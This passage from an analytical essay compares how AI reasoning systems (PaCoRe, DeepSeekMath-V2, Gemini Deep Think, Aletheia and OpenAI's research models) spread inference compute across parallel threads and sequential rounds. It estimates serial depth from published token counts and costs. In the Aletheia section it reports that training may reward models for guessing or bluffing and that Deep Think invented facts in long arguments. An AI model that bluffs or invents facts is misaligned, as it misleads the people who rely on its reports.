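2. Software cuts each finished thread down to its final conclusion and discards the reasoning before it. These conclusions are the messages, and together they have to fit in the context window.
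3. A new set of threads starts. Each one reads the problem and all the messages, which the prompt presents as "reference responses", and writes its own full solution.
4. The system repeats the second and third steps as often as the schedule requires. The last round has a single thread, whose conclusion is the answer.

The second step lets the total work grow to millions of tokens while no thread has to read more than a few pages from each of its predecessors. When Hu and colleagues passed on the complete threads instead, accuracy fell as the run grew, and the run soon reached the limit of the context window. The drawback of the second step is that a useful lemma is lost unless the thread repeated it in its conclusion. ParaThinker's summary, by contrast, can attend to the complete threads, but ParaThinker merges them only once.

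An ordinary reasoning model may not be good at the third step. On programming problems, the untrained model tended to ignore the messages and start from scratch, which the researchers call "reasoning solipsism". A thread that starts over still counts toward serial depth, even though it doesn't build on earlier work.

Hu and colleagues therefore trained an 8-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on the synthesis step. They stored 24 earlier answers to each problem, gave the model 16 to 24 of them as messages, and rewarded it for a correct final answer. For mathematics, they kept only problems on which some, but fewer than 9, of the 24 stored answers were right, so that copying the most common answer would rarely give the right one. Later they narrowed the set to problems that the partly trained model solved only some of the time. As training went on, the model more often produced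 right answers from messages that were all wrong, which neither voting nor selection can do.

The table gives the results on HMMT 2025. The vote uses answers from the model as it was before synthesis training.

| Run | Threads in each round | Score | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, one attempt | 1 | 75.4% | 48,000 |
| Vote of 16 | 16 | 85.9% | 773,000 |
| Vote of 256 | 256 | 84.7% | 12.4 million |
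| PaCoRe, low | 4, then 1 | 88.1% | 243,000 |
| PaCoRe, medium | 16, then 1 | 92.9% | 869,000 |
| PaCoRe, high | 32, then 4, then 1 | 94.5% | 1.8 million |
| GPT-5 | One ordinary answer | 93.2% | 16,000 |

The 8-billion-parameter model scored 1.3 percentage points higher than GPT-5, a difference of less than half a problem on the 30-problem contest set. It used about two million tokens, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-5.

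Going from 4 threads to 16 with the same number of rounds raised the score by 4.8 points. The step from medium to high added 1.6 points, but the effect of the extra round is harder to isolate because that step also doubles the first round from 16 threads to 32. The number of threads in the middle round made little difference, with scores of 94.0%, 94.6% and 94.0% for 2, 4 and 8 threads. Hu and colleagues also tried a schedule with one thread in every round, and found that it used the same number of threads less effectively than running them in parallel. The ten-step experiment by Venkatraman and colleagues is better evidence of what rounds contribute on their own.

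### A pool of proofs and critiques

When a contest problem has a numerical answer, researchers can score the merged answer automatically. For proofs, the system needs another way to tell progress from error. DeepSeekMath-V2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses a single model that can both write and criticise proofs.

Shao and colleagues first trained a verifier on proofs that mathematicians had graded as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fatal flaws. A verifier can be rewarded for guessing the right grade even if it reports a fault that doesn't exist. They therefore trained another model to check whether the reported faults existed, and included its judgement in the verifier's reward. They then used the verifier to train the proof writer, which was also rewarded for assessing its own work accurately. Without such training, models often accept proofs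 with obvious gaps.

For the hardest problems, the search starts with 64 proofs and writes 64 critiques of each, or 4,096 in all. It ranks the proofs by average grade and keeps the best 64. It pairs each of these with 8 of its critiques, preferring those that found a fault, and writes one revised proof for every pair. This adds up to 512 new proofs to the pool. The search repeats these steps up to 16 times, stopping early if a proof passes all 64 checks.

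The system solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with this method. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates on which the best human score was 90. Human experts, not the system, graded the final proofs. When the model failed to solve a problem fully, it usually identified real faults in its own proof. This matters for open problems, where mathematicians can waste time on a wrong proof presented as correct. Still, 64 checks by the same model are not independent, and a gap that the model cannot recognise would pass them all.

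In a simpler experiment in the same work, Shao and colleagues ran 32 threads on each of a set of olympiad-level problems, with no exchange between threads. Each thread revised its own proof, for up to eight attempts in a row. Average proof quality rose substantially with the number of attempts. The proof the model graded highest was better still, so self-assessment helped both in revising a proof and in choosing among the 32. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) adapts the larger search for other models, but uses the harshest critiques of a proof in each revision.

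### How much serial depth do the rounds add?

The following table counts a stage whenever a new set of threads has to wait for the results of an earlier one.

| Method | Threads in each stage | What the next stage reads | Stages in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Any number | Nothing; software counts the answers | 1 |
| ParaThinker | 8, 1 | The stored keys and values of every path | 2 |
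| PaCoRe, high | 32, 4, 1 | The conclusion of every thread | 3 |
| Parallel-Distill-Refine, longest of the three schedules | 16, 8, 4, 1 | A summary or two selected drafts | 4, plus distilling |
| Recursive Self-Aggregation | 16 each time | Four random solutions | About 10 |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 search | 64 proofs, then up to 512 per iteration, with critiques of each | One proof and one critique | Up to 34 |

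The DeepSeekMath-V2 search has 34 stages. The model writes the first proofs and then critiques them, which takes two stages, and each of the 16 iterations that follow has one stage of revision and one of critique. A proof from the last iteration can therefore descend from 16 earlier versions, each of which the model corrected in response to a specific objection, even though the system also works on a very large number of proofs in parallel.

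PaCoRe's token counts allow a rough estimate of D. If the 32 threads of the first round are as long as the starting model's single attempts, they use about 1.54 million of the 1.8 million tokens. That leaves about 52,000 tokens for each of the five later threads. The longest dependent path is then about 48,000 + 52,000 + 52,000, or 152,000 tokens, roughly three times a single attempt. The average width is about 12. Google describes Deep Think as combining several solutions at once, which is consistent with any number of merging stages.

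Width also adds much less running time than depth. When Wen and colleagues ran a small model on a single chip, writing sixteen paths at once took less than twice as long as writing one path of the same length. Most of the time goes to reading the model's parameters from memory, and all the paths can share each reading. Sixteen rounds in a row would take about sixteen times as long as one. If a system has enough chips for all its threads, a run of many hours therefore suggests long threads, many rounds or slow tools.

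## What has Google disclosed about how Deep Think spends its hours?

Deep Think is a setting in which Google's Gemini models spend extra computing power on a hard problem before answering. Google describes this work as parallel but has published much less about how long the threads are or how many rounds they go through.

### The olympiad run and the first release

In Google's olympiad announcement of 21 July 2025, Luong and Lockhart describe the structure of Deep Think's reasoning in one sentence, quoted earlier, which says that the model explores and combines several solutions at once instead of following "a single, linear chain of thought". The rest of their description is about how Google prepared the model. Google trained it on multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving data, gave it access to a collection of good solutions, and added general hints about olympiad problems to its instructions.

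The system kept to the contest's time limit of 4.5 hours a session. At 50 tokens a second, the speed assumed in the earlier examples, one thread could write 810,000 tokens in that time, which is the upper limit on D for any one problem. Each session has three problems, and Luong and Lockhart do not say whether the system worked on them at the same time. If it took them in turn, D averaged at most 270,000 per problem. The organisers confirmed that the solutions were complete and correct but did not examine the system, so Google is the only source for how it worked.

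*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report from the same month, adds that Deep Think produces several hypotheses and critiques them before reaching an answer. A critique has to come after the hypothesis it addresses, so at least two steps must happen in sequence, though both could happen inside one thread.

On 1 August 2025, Google released a faster version of Deep Think to subscribers. The release post, *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app*, says that the olympiad version "takes hours to reason about complex math problems". It describes the model as considering many ideas at once, "even revising or combining different ideas over time", which fits several rounds better than a single merge at the end. The post also credits a longer "thinking time", which suggests that Google increased depth as well as width, in unknown proportions.

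Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) gives a context window of a million tokens and an output limit of 192,000. At 50 tokens a second, a thread generates 192,000 tokens in 64 minutes. If the limit covers everything a thread generates, including its reasoning, a run of several hours at that speed needs several threads in sequence, and four would nearly fill an olympiad session. But the limit may apply only to the answer the user sees, and the card describes the released version, not the slower olympiad one. Slow generation could also explain a long run, since a single thread of 192,000 tokens would last about four and a half hours at 12 tokens a second.

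The released version of Deep Think scored 60.7% on the 2025 olympiad problems with one graded answer per problem. The ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, apparently even with the best of 32 attempts. Google had also given Deep Think extra training, so the difference does not show how much the parallel structure contributed.

*Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Is Google's Most Advanced AI Model to Date* (Johnivan, 2025) calls Deep Think "a multi-agent AI model", a term that Google's release post does not use. The Decoder compared it with self-consistency, which takes a majority vote on final answers, and with Tree-of-Thought, in which a model branches out from partial solutions and pursues the promising ones. Majority voting cannot choose between olympiad proofs, and nothing in Google's description points specifically to a tree search. Epoch AI, whose evaluation Google commissioned, assumed less and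 used the vaguer label "high compute".

### The programming contest

Google's clearest description of an exchange between threads concerns a different contest, the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, where university teams have five hours to solve twelve problems. A version of Deep Think competed there in September 2025. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, explain that several Gemini agents each propose a solution, run code and tests, and then "iterate the solutions based on all attempts".

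This is close to run (e) in the earlier examples, because agents in a later round can build on what any agent found in an earlier one. Lin and Cheng do not say how many agents or rounds the system used, or whether each agent read the other attempts in full.

The system solved eight problems within 45 minutes and two more within three hours. At 50 tokens a second, one thread could write 135,000 tokens in 45 minutes, or fewer if it spent some of that time waiting for tests. Google also gives a "combined total time" of 677 minutes, more than twice the length of the five-hour contest. This is the sum of the overlapping times for all ten problems, not the length of any run.

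Lin and Cheng write that the result built directly on the olympiad system, but they don't say that the olympiad system used the same exchange. The two tasks also differ in how a system can check its work. Agents can run a program to see whether it passes a test, but a model or a person has to judge a proof written in ordinary language.

Google described the next generation more briefly. In November 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* presented Deep Think as an optional setting of Gemini 3 Pro that improves problem solving while the model answers. The August card had presented it as a model. When Google released the new version, it attributed the high test scores to "advanced parallel reasoning to explore multiple hypotheses simultaneously", but did not describe how Deep Think gets from several hypotheses to one answer.

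### Aletheia puts Deep Think in a loop

In February 2026, Google published an account of Aletheia, a research agent built on Deep Think. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, describe three subagents. A Generator writes a candidate solution, a Verifier looks for flaws, and a Reviser makes repairs. A flowchart by Luong and Mirrokni (2026), in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*, shows what can happen after each check:

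- If the Verifier finds the solution correct, Aletheia returns it.
- If the solution needs minor fixes, the Reviser changes it and the Verifier checks it again.
- If the solution has a critical flaw, the Generator starts again.

The loop ends when the Verifier approves a solution or the number of attempts reaches a preset limit. Each subagent makes several calls to a Gemini model, so every step may contain parallel threads.

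The separate Verifier addresses a weakness of long threads. Feng and colleagues found that a model catches more of its own mistakes when it is given only the finished solution, without the reasoning that led to it. They suggest that training may reward the model for guessing or bluffing, or that a long line of reasoning may make a wrong conclusion look more probable. If the second explanation is right, withholding earlier text from the Verifier helps, as it did for some of the restarted runs in the InftyThink experiments.

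The loop makes a run longer, but how much it adds to serial depth depends on whether the system revises a solution or starts over. Suppose that generation takes 100,000 tokens on its longest path, and that each check and each revision takes 20,000. A solution that passes after two revisions has a D of 100,000 + 20,000 + 2 × 40,000, or 200,000 tokens. If the Verifier instead rejects two solutions outright and accepts the third, the run takes as long as writing 360,000 tokens in sequence. But if the Generator starts each time from the bare problem, the accepted solution depends on only 120,000 of those tokens, including its check. Google's flowchart shows the restart but not whether the Generator receives notes on the failed attempt.

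The Verifier's approval is less reliable on harder problems. Aletheia returned solutions to 29 of 30 olympiad-style problems, and these scored 96%. It answered fewer than 60% of a set of PhD-level exercises, and more than 82% of those answers were correct. Feng and colleagues also ran an earlier version, with a weaker base model, on 700 of the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions that a public database listed as open. It returned 212 answers. Of the 200 that human experts could grade, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 13 correctly answered the intended question.

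Feng and colleagues report how much compute Aletheia used on FirstProof, a set of ten research problems that academic mathematicians released in February 2026, but not how many hours it ran. They give the compute for each solution as a multiple of what one earlier Erdős solution took. Problem 7 took about ten times as much as any run they had seen before. Aletheia ran twice and answered the same six problems both times. For each of the six, most of the experts consulted judged at least one answer correct. On the other four problems, Aletheia either reported failure or produced nothing within a time limit whose length they do not give.

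### What the compute curves measure

Feng and colleagues also plotted Deep Think's score against the computing power it used at inference. They tested it on the 30 olympiad-style problems from the IMO-ProofBench benchmark and on the PhD-level exercises, an internal set called FutureMath Basic. The model ran once per problem at each level of compute, without tools, and human experts graded the answers.

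The logarithmic horizontal axis shows total inference compute in relative units. Feng and colleagues mention individual solutions at the "2^7" and "2^8" scales, or 128 and 256 times a base amount that they do not convert into tokens or hours. The axis is therefore closer to total work, W, than to serial depth, and it does not measure time.

Google's researchers write that they could adjust the compute because Deep Think explores several ideas in parallel. This suggests that they varied the number of threads, but they do not say so directly and may also have changed the number of rounds or the length of the threads. Length alone is unlikely to explain such a wide range, because if a thread at the 256 scale reached the released version's limit of 192,000 tokens, a thread at the base scale would have only 750.

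Neither account gives a gain per doubling, but the plots allow rough estimates. On the olympiad-style problems, the January 2026 version of Deep Think peaked at about 90%, and the vertical axis starts at 30%, so the score rose by at most about 60 points. If the curve covers the eight doublings from 1 to 256, the average gain was at most about 7.5 points per doubling. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so luck on a single problem could account for almost half of that gain.

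The curve for the PhD-level exercises starts at 0%, reaches an early peak of 30%, then fluctuates and ends at about 38%. Under the same assumption, the average gain is a little under 5 points per doubling of compute. Most of the gain came early, and the compute after the first peak added only about 8 points.

Feng and colleagues report that gains on the olympiad-style problems continued over orders of magnitude of compute and eventually levelled off, but they don't say at what scale. Luong and Mirrokni describe scores as rising steadily with compute for both the July 2025 and January 2026 versions. The January version reached the same score as the July version with about a hundredth of the compute, so half a year of improvements to the model did as much as a roughly hundredfold increase in the size of a run.

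Aletheia scored higher than any Deep Think run on both tests, with less compute than the largest runs. It scored 93% on the olympiad-style problems, about one problem more than Deep Think's best, and roughly 46% on the PhD-level exercises. So the way the work was arranged made some difference. But Aletheia adds dependent steps, a separate check and the option of giving no answer, so its lead cannot be attributed specifically to serial depth.

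In a further comparison on the Erdős questions, Deep Think, with the same base model and about twice Aletheia's average compute, solved 8 of the 13 questions that Aletheia had answered correctly. Because the researchers chose only questions Aletheia had solved, the comparison could not show whether Deep Think would have solved any that Aletheia missed. But Deep Think also made mistakes and invented facts in longer arguments, which convinced Feng and colleagues that more inference compute would not be enough for research mathematics, so they turned to the design of the agent.

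### From Gemini 3 to Gemini 4

Google's later documents give many scores but little detail about how Deep Think structures its reasoning. In February 2026, Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* announced an upgraded version with gold-medal performance on the 2025 olympiad. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* describes the mode as built on Gemini 3.1 Pro and reports an olympiad score of 81.5%. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026), this score is an average over four runs, scored as "pass@1". Under pass@1, each run submits one answer for grading, but it may have used more than one thread to produce that answer.

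*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a benchmark of problems written in a formal language, allowed the base model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, up to 64,000 tokens per call. At 50 tokens a second, that is about 21 minutes of writing, so a three-hour path would need more than eight such calls in a row. The limit was a setting for that test, and Deep Think may use longer calls.

Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index, which has entries up to November 2026, lists only one card under Deep Think's name, from August 2025. It also lists an October 2026 card for Gemini 4 Argon. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers safeguards, monitoring and the risk of misuse. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, credits another model in the family with "long horizon capabilities". The phrase refers to long tasks and could describe a system with any of the structures compared here.

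Google has been more open about systems in which many agents work together. In August, Google (2026) described Teamwork, a framework in which teams of agents "collaborate, critique, and iterate over hours or days". Teamwork solved seven open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science using the smaller model Gemini 3.7 Flash. The "hours or days" refer to how long the team worked, and a single agent may have worked for much less time.

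*DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reported that in December 2026 Google DeepMind and the number theorist Carlo Pagano posted two papers based on the work of Cogentic, a multi-agent system running on an unreleased version of Gemini 4. Cogentic proved a case of a 1984 conjecture by Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra about number systems in which factorisation into primes can fail to be unique.

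A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), describes how the system works. In each round, a coordinator divides the problem into several directions, and independent provers explore them in parallel. The coordinator is not allowed to guess the answer or favour a direction. One group of reviewers looks for flaws in each draft separately, while another compares the round's drafts to find shared blind spots. The system keeps any sound lemmas from rejected drafts, checks them again and enters them in a permanent ledger. The ledger also records dead ends, unlike Intern-S1-MO's library of validated lemmas.

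The proof developed in stages, each building on the last. Cogentic first found a bound that grew slowly, then a constant bound. After the researchers encouraged it to go further, it found the exact average that Cohen and Lenstra had predicted. Aletheia2, the successor to Aletheia, helped Pagano understand and generalise the argument. Neither news account gives the length of the run or the number of provers. Cogentic is a separate system from Deep Think, so its ledger and reviewers are not evidence of how the 2025 olympiad system was organised.

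### Which structures fit Google's statements?

For Deep Think itself, Google has not disclosed:

- how many threads work on a problem, and whether the number depends on its difficulty;
- how long each thread is, and whether it can restart from a summary;
- how often threads exchange results, and whether they pass on full solutions, summaries or only conclusions;
- how the system chooses or writes the final answer.

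For Aletheia, the last point is partly known, because the Verifier has to approve an answer. Google has not disclosed the steps inside the Generator, where Deep Think runs. The table compares Google's statements about the olympiad system with several possible structures.

| Structure | Compatible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One thread, with or without summary handoffs | No | Google contrasts the system with a single chain |
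| Fresh attempts, one after another | No | The model explores solutions simultaneously |
| Independent threads, with a checker picking one unchanged | Hardly | The model combines solutions |
| Independent threads and one merge | Yes | This fits the July wording; "over time" in August suggests more |
| Several rounds with exchange between threads | Yes | Google describes this for the programming contest |
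| Parallel threads that each restart from summaries | Yes, with a merge | Google does not describe how it handles a full context window |

Structures compatible with Google's description can differ greatly in depth even when they take the same time. Suppose many threads run in parallel for four hours, each making ten fresh attempts of 24 minutes, and a final thread then spends half an hour combining the best results. At 50 tokens a second, each attempt has 72,000 tokens and the merge has 90,000, so D is 162,000. If each thread instead reasoned continuously for all four hours before the merge, D would be 810,000. Both runs would take 4.5 hours and fit Google's description of exploring and combining several solutions at once.

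## Do OpenAI's hours-long runs follow a single chain?

OpenAI's system for the 2025 olympiad solved the same five problems as Google's. Its developers later said that the run used parallel computing, although their announcement of a model that "thinks for hours" had suggested one long chain. OpenAI's attempts at research problems in February 2026 involved retries and human selection. A single chain is more plausible for most of the 372 results it released in October 2026, but the published figures also fit other structures.

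### The olympiad run

Scientific American reported that the system worked within the contest's time limit, without internet access or other tools. It scored 35 out of 42 points. Three former olympiad medallists hired by OpenAI read each proof and had to agree on whether it was correct.

The clearest account of the run is Sequoia Capital's interview with the three researchers behind it, *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. One of them, Noam Brown, said that besides having the model think for a very long time, the work "also involved scaling up parallel compute". He mentioned a "multi-agent component" but would not go into detail about the techniques. The average width of the run was therefore above 1, though Brown did not say how many agents it used.

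Brown also did not explain whether the agents exchanged results. Google says that Deep Think combines solutions, so its threads probably did not work in isolation. Brown's wording, however, fits a set of independent attempts with a checker at the end as well as it fits several rounds of shared work.

The interviewer, Sonya Huang, said reasoning time had advanced from about a tenth of a minute to about a hundred minutes. At 50 tokens a second, one thread would produce 300,000 tokens in a hundred minutes, which would fit in a million-token context window without a restart.

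Extra computing power did not always help. Sheryl Hsu, another of the researchers, said the team "threw a lot of compute" at the sixth problem, and the model eventually replied that it had no answer. Her remark leaves unclear whether that compute went into longer threads or more of them. The third researcher, Alex Wei, said models were better at problems with many small steps than at hard combinatorics, which often calls for a leap of insight.

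The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reported that the critic Gary Marcus had asked about the architecture and the cost per problem, and that OpenAI had disclosed neither. A published cost would have set a limit on total work. The same article mentions a related model, trained partly with the same reinforcement learning system, that wrote code without a break for nearly ten hours in a programming contest. The number of threads it ran, like the olympiad model's, was not reported.

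### First Proof

In February 2026, OpenAI tried an unfinished model on First Proof, the ten research problems that Google's Aletheia also attempted. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) quotes the researcher James Lee on the aim of the model's training, which was that it could "think continuously for many hours and remain highly confident in its conclusions". The actual procedure was less continuous:

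- Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts.
- After feedback from experts, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs.
- They arranged exchanges between the model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style.
- For some problems, they chose the best of a few attempts.

In a graph of such a run, a suggestion to retry a strategy is an arrow from an old attempt to a new one. It works like a summary handoff, except that the summary is written by a person who has seen which attempts went wrong. A critique from ChatGPT adds another arrow if the model changes its argument in response. Choosing the best of a few attempts adds width to the graph, and a person does the checking.

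This selection can raise the success rate considerably if the person choosing can recognise a correct proof. OpenAI's staff could not always do so. They first thought the proof for problem 2 was probably correct, but changed their minds after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. They still thought at least five of the ten proofs were likely to be right.

The model also changed during the test. Lee said it solved problems 9 and 10 first and at least three more as its training continued, and that it solved problem 4 two days after problem 6. The model was training during those two days, so the gap doesn't show how long it thought about problem 4.

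According to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*, the researchers did not keep clear records of the transcripts, which makes it hard to reconstruct any run's graph. They later developed a prompting method that needed no human help, but had tested it on only one of the proofs.

First Proof's organisers then held a second round with stricter rules and only publicly available models. The entrants were ChatGPT-5.5 Pro and three systems from academic groups. Scientific American reported that at least one system gave an essentially correct answer to six or seven of the ten problems, but that people still had to work hard to find the good proofs among a lot of worthless output.

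### The unit-distance disproof

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that, for a given number of points, no arrangement produces many more such pairs than a suitably chosen square grid. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* explains that the model found an arrangement that does by building a highly symmetrical lattice in a higher dimension and mapping it back to the plane. Several mathematicians checked the proof at OpenAI's request, and one of them, Will Sawin, has since improved the construction.

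The mathematician Thomas Bloom, quoted in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, said that AI often gets its most surprising results by "persevering down the paths that a human may have dismissed". He credited its great patience and knowledge of many technical methods. The commentary attributes the disproof to chain-of-thought reasoning.

Neither observation shows that there was only one chain. A single thread can follow an unpromising path for hours, but a system with many threads can also use a few of them to explore paths that a person would skip. Each thread in a parallel run has its own chain of thought. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* later describes the discovery as happening during an evaluation of the model, which is compatible with either kind of run.

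### Ten results for $2,000

That August 2026 post announced ten results on problems where no one had made progress on the main question for at least a decade. An internal version of Astra, which was OpenAI's next major model at the time, produced the results. People then wrote the papers with the model's help, and the model translated each argument into Lean.

OpenAI put the cost of finding the solutions at "roughly $2,000 at Sol API rates". Willison took this as the cost of each problem. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, took it as the cost of all ten, as did a Forbes report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Astra Solved Decades-Old Math Problems For $2,000*.

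OpenAI's wording supports the second reading, because it refers to "the total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems". On that reading, the average result cost $200, which buys about 6.7 million output tokens at $30 per million. That is a tenth of the limit calculated earlier from Willison's figure. OpenAI's later price for Astra does not affect the estimate, because the company converted its token count to dollars at Sol's rates.

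| Reading of the $2,000 | Tokens per result, at most | Time for one thread at 50 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| Total for all ten results | 6.7 million on average | 37 hours |
| Cost of each result | 67 million | 15 days |

A single chain is easier to imagine at 37 hours than at 15 days, but a run near either limit would fill a million-token context window several times, so it would have needed handoffs, parallel threads or both. Any money spent on input tokens would leave less for output tokens.

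The figure probably excludes the cost of failed attempts. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* describes it as the cost of the tokens for successful solutions. Brown, whom thezvi quotes, said OpenAI had also tried other major problems without success and had not spent much on each.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, later gave the ten problems to the company's Claude Fable model with a generic prompt and no internet access. Within 24 hours he had solutions to five of them. At 50 tokens a second, a single thread can write at most 4.3 million tokens in 24 hours. If Fable worked at about that speed, none of the five solutions needed a longer chain of dependent reasoning. However, Alpöge already knew that an AI system could solve the problems, which OpenAI did not know when it chose them.

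### What the narrations of the reasoning show

OpenAI published what it called the model's narration of its thinking with each of the ten solutions. Willison describes these documents as model-written reconstructions based on reasoning traces that OpenAI did not publish. Because they are not transcripts, they may leave out dead ends, abandoned approaches and returns to earlier ideas.

One of the proofs extends earlier work by the computer scientist Henry Yuen, who found its narration "interesting but opaque". The proof shows that when players in a two-player quantum game must win many copies of the game at once, their chance of winning all of them falls exponentially with the number of copies. Yuen had proved a weaker, polynomial version in 2016. He says the narration begins with the problem, moves to a particular mathematical construction by a leap of intuition, and then gives the calculations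 that show it works. He still wanted to know why anyone would have tried that construction.

Yuen's description contains no failed attempt between the problem and the idea, but the model may have made some. A reconstruction can easily omit ten hours of failed calculations, and a writer who knows the solution has little reason to include them. A reconstruction can also present parallel work as a single chain. If one of sixteen threads had found the construction and another had completed the calculation, the narration could still read as Yuen describes.

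To identify returns to earlier ideas, a reader would need the original text and a record of which thread wrote each part and what text was available to it. A return would appear as a later passage that used an abandoned calculation. In an account written afterward, "this led back to the first idea" might describe such a return, a second thread that reached the idea independently, or just a convenient order for the explanation.

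### 372 results, mostly from one prompt each

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* introduced a much larger public collection of results from an internal model, with Lean proofs for many of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the collection consisted of 722 papers on 372 open problems. OpenAI considered 63% of the problems fully solved and had solved special cases of another 27%. By 10 October, 42% had a complete Lean proof, and OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen.

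Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reported OpenAI's statement that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all of them did. It also quotes Scientific American's contrast with the swarm of 10,000 agents that OpenAI used earlier to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Given that contrast, the October agent probably did not direct a large team.

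The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the most compute-intensive version of ChatGPT. Individual runs could have been much longer or shorter. For example, if ten of the 372 results had each used the equivalent of 60 hours, the other 362 would have averaged less than an hour and a half.

The average also has to be read alongside the failures. Leech and colleagues point out that the model attempted about 4,000 problems, so it produced results on about 9% of them. If every attempt had used the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the project would have taken 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each result. A single run may take little compute, but nobody knew in advance which runs would succeed.

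OpenAI published the prompts for ten of the results, along with ten summaries of the model's reasoning. Leech and colleagues object to calling these summaries "reasoning traces" because they are compressed accounts of the model's attempts. The doubts about the August narrations therefore apply to these summaries too.

### What does an hour of ChatGPT Pro contain?

ChatGPT Pro may run several threads at once, so it may produce more tokens in an hour than a single thread could generate. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pro* said the first version, o1 pro mode, "uses more compute to think harder". That could mean longer threads or more of them, and *Higher Reasoning* noted at the time that OpenAI had not disclosed the method.

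OpenAI was more specific when it introduced GPT-5 Pro in August 2025. It said the model thinks for longer and uses parallel test-time compute, which means some of the extra computation for an answer runs side by side. It did not say how many threads there were or how they reached a common answer. Later versions may work differently. The Decoder's *OpenAI paper reveals three GPT-5.6 Pro models* lists separate Pro versions of all three GPT-5.6 models. On a test of multi-step analysis, Sol Pro completed 31.5% of the tasks correctly, compared with 28.7% for the standard Sol. This small gain from the Pro setting doesn't separate the effects of longer thinking and parallel computation.

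OpenAI does not say in its October announcement which version of Pro it used as the unit. Leech and colleagues estimate that three hours correspond "very roughly" to between 1 million and 20 million tokens. If $2,000 was the total, the August average was up to 6.7 million tokens, which falls within this range.

Suppose that one thread writes 100 tokens a second, twice the speed assumed in the earlier examples. In three hours it produces 1.08 million tokens. Dividing the estimate by this number gives:

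- at the lower end, 1 million ÷ 1.08 million ≈ 0.9 threads;
- at the upper end, 20 million ÷ 1.08 million ≈ 18.5 threads.

A three-hour run could therefore have used anywhere from one to about nineteen parallel threads. At 50 tokens a second, the range would be two to thirty-seven.

This calculation assumes that the runs actually lasted three hours. OpenAI gave an amount of computing power expressed as hours of another product, which is a different thing. The following examples have very different running times, but all fit within Leech and colleagues' estimate at 100 tokens a second, before any text for combining results:

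| Possible run | W | D | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thread at the lower end | 1 million | 1 million | 2.8 hours |
| One line of work with handoffs | 20 million | 20 million | 56 hours |
| Nineteen independent threads | 20 million | 1.05 million | 2.9 hours |
| Sixty-four independent threads | 20 million | 312,500 | 52 minutes |

The first example could be a single chain in the strict sense if the model's context window held a million tokens. With the same window, the second would need at least nineteen handoffs. The last has as many threads as the cycle double cover run had subagents, and finishes in about the same time. Leech and colleagues say the compute figure rules out swarms of 10,000 agents. The arithmetic supports them, since each agent would have at most 2,000 tokens, but the figure does not by itself rule out 64 agents.

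The first two examples fit OpenAI's statement about a single agent most naturally. The third is still possible if the model runs parallel threads inside one answer, as GPT-5 Pro did, and OpenAI counts the whole process as one agent. The internal model may also need more computing power per token than ChatGPT Pro. If it needed twice as much, the same compute would produce half as many tokens, and all the estimates of W would halve.

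### Results made in other ways

At least one result in the October release, on the Riemann zeta function, was an exception to the usual procedure. The function's zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The unresolved zeros lie in a vertical strip between real parts 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the central line, at 1/2. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none of the zeros in the strip has a real part below 1/8 either, so the proof rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip. Earlier results had ruled them out only in thin, narrowing regions along its edges.

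OpenAI said that this result did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours' worth of compute. That is a reasonable guess for a 199-page proof, but a different procedure could also mean more agents, more prompts or help from people. The page count is also a poor guide to serial depth, because a long proof may consist of lemmas that each depend on the one before, or of cases that separate threads can handle at the same time.

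Some results may also depend on a longer chain than their own run. The release includes a 62-page proof on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks if an algorithm can decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release. If the model had those results when it began, the dependent chain includes the longer of the two earlier runs as well as the final one. With 1 million tokens for each run, D would be 2 million and W would be 3 million. If the model instead assumed the two statements before they were proved, all three runs could have happened at once, and D would be only 1 million.

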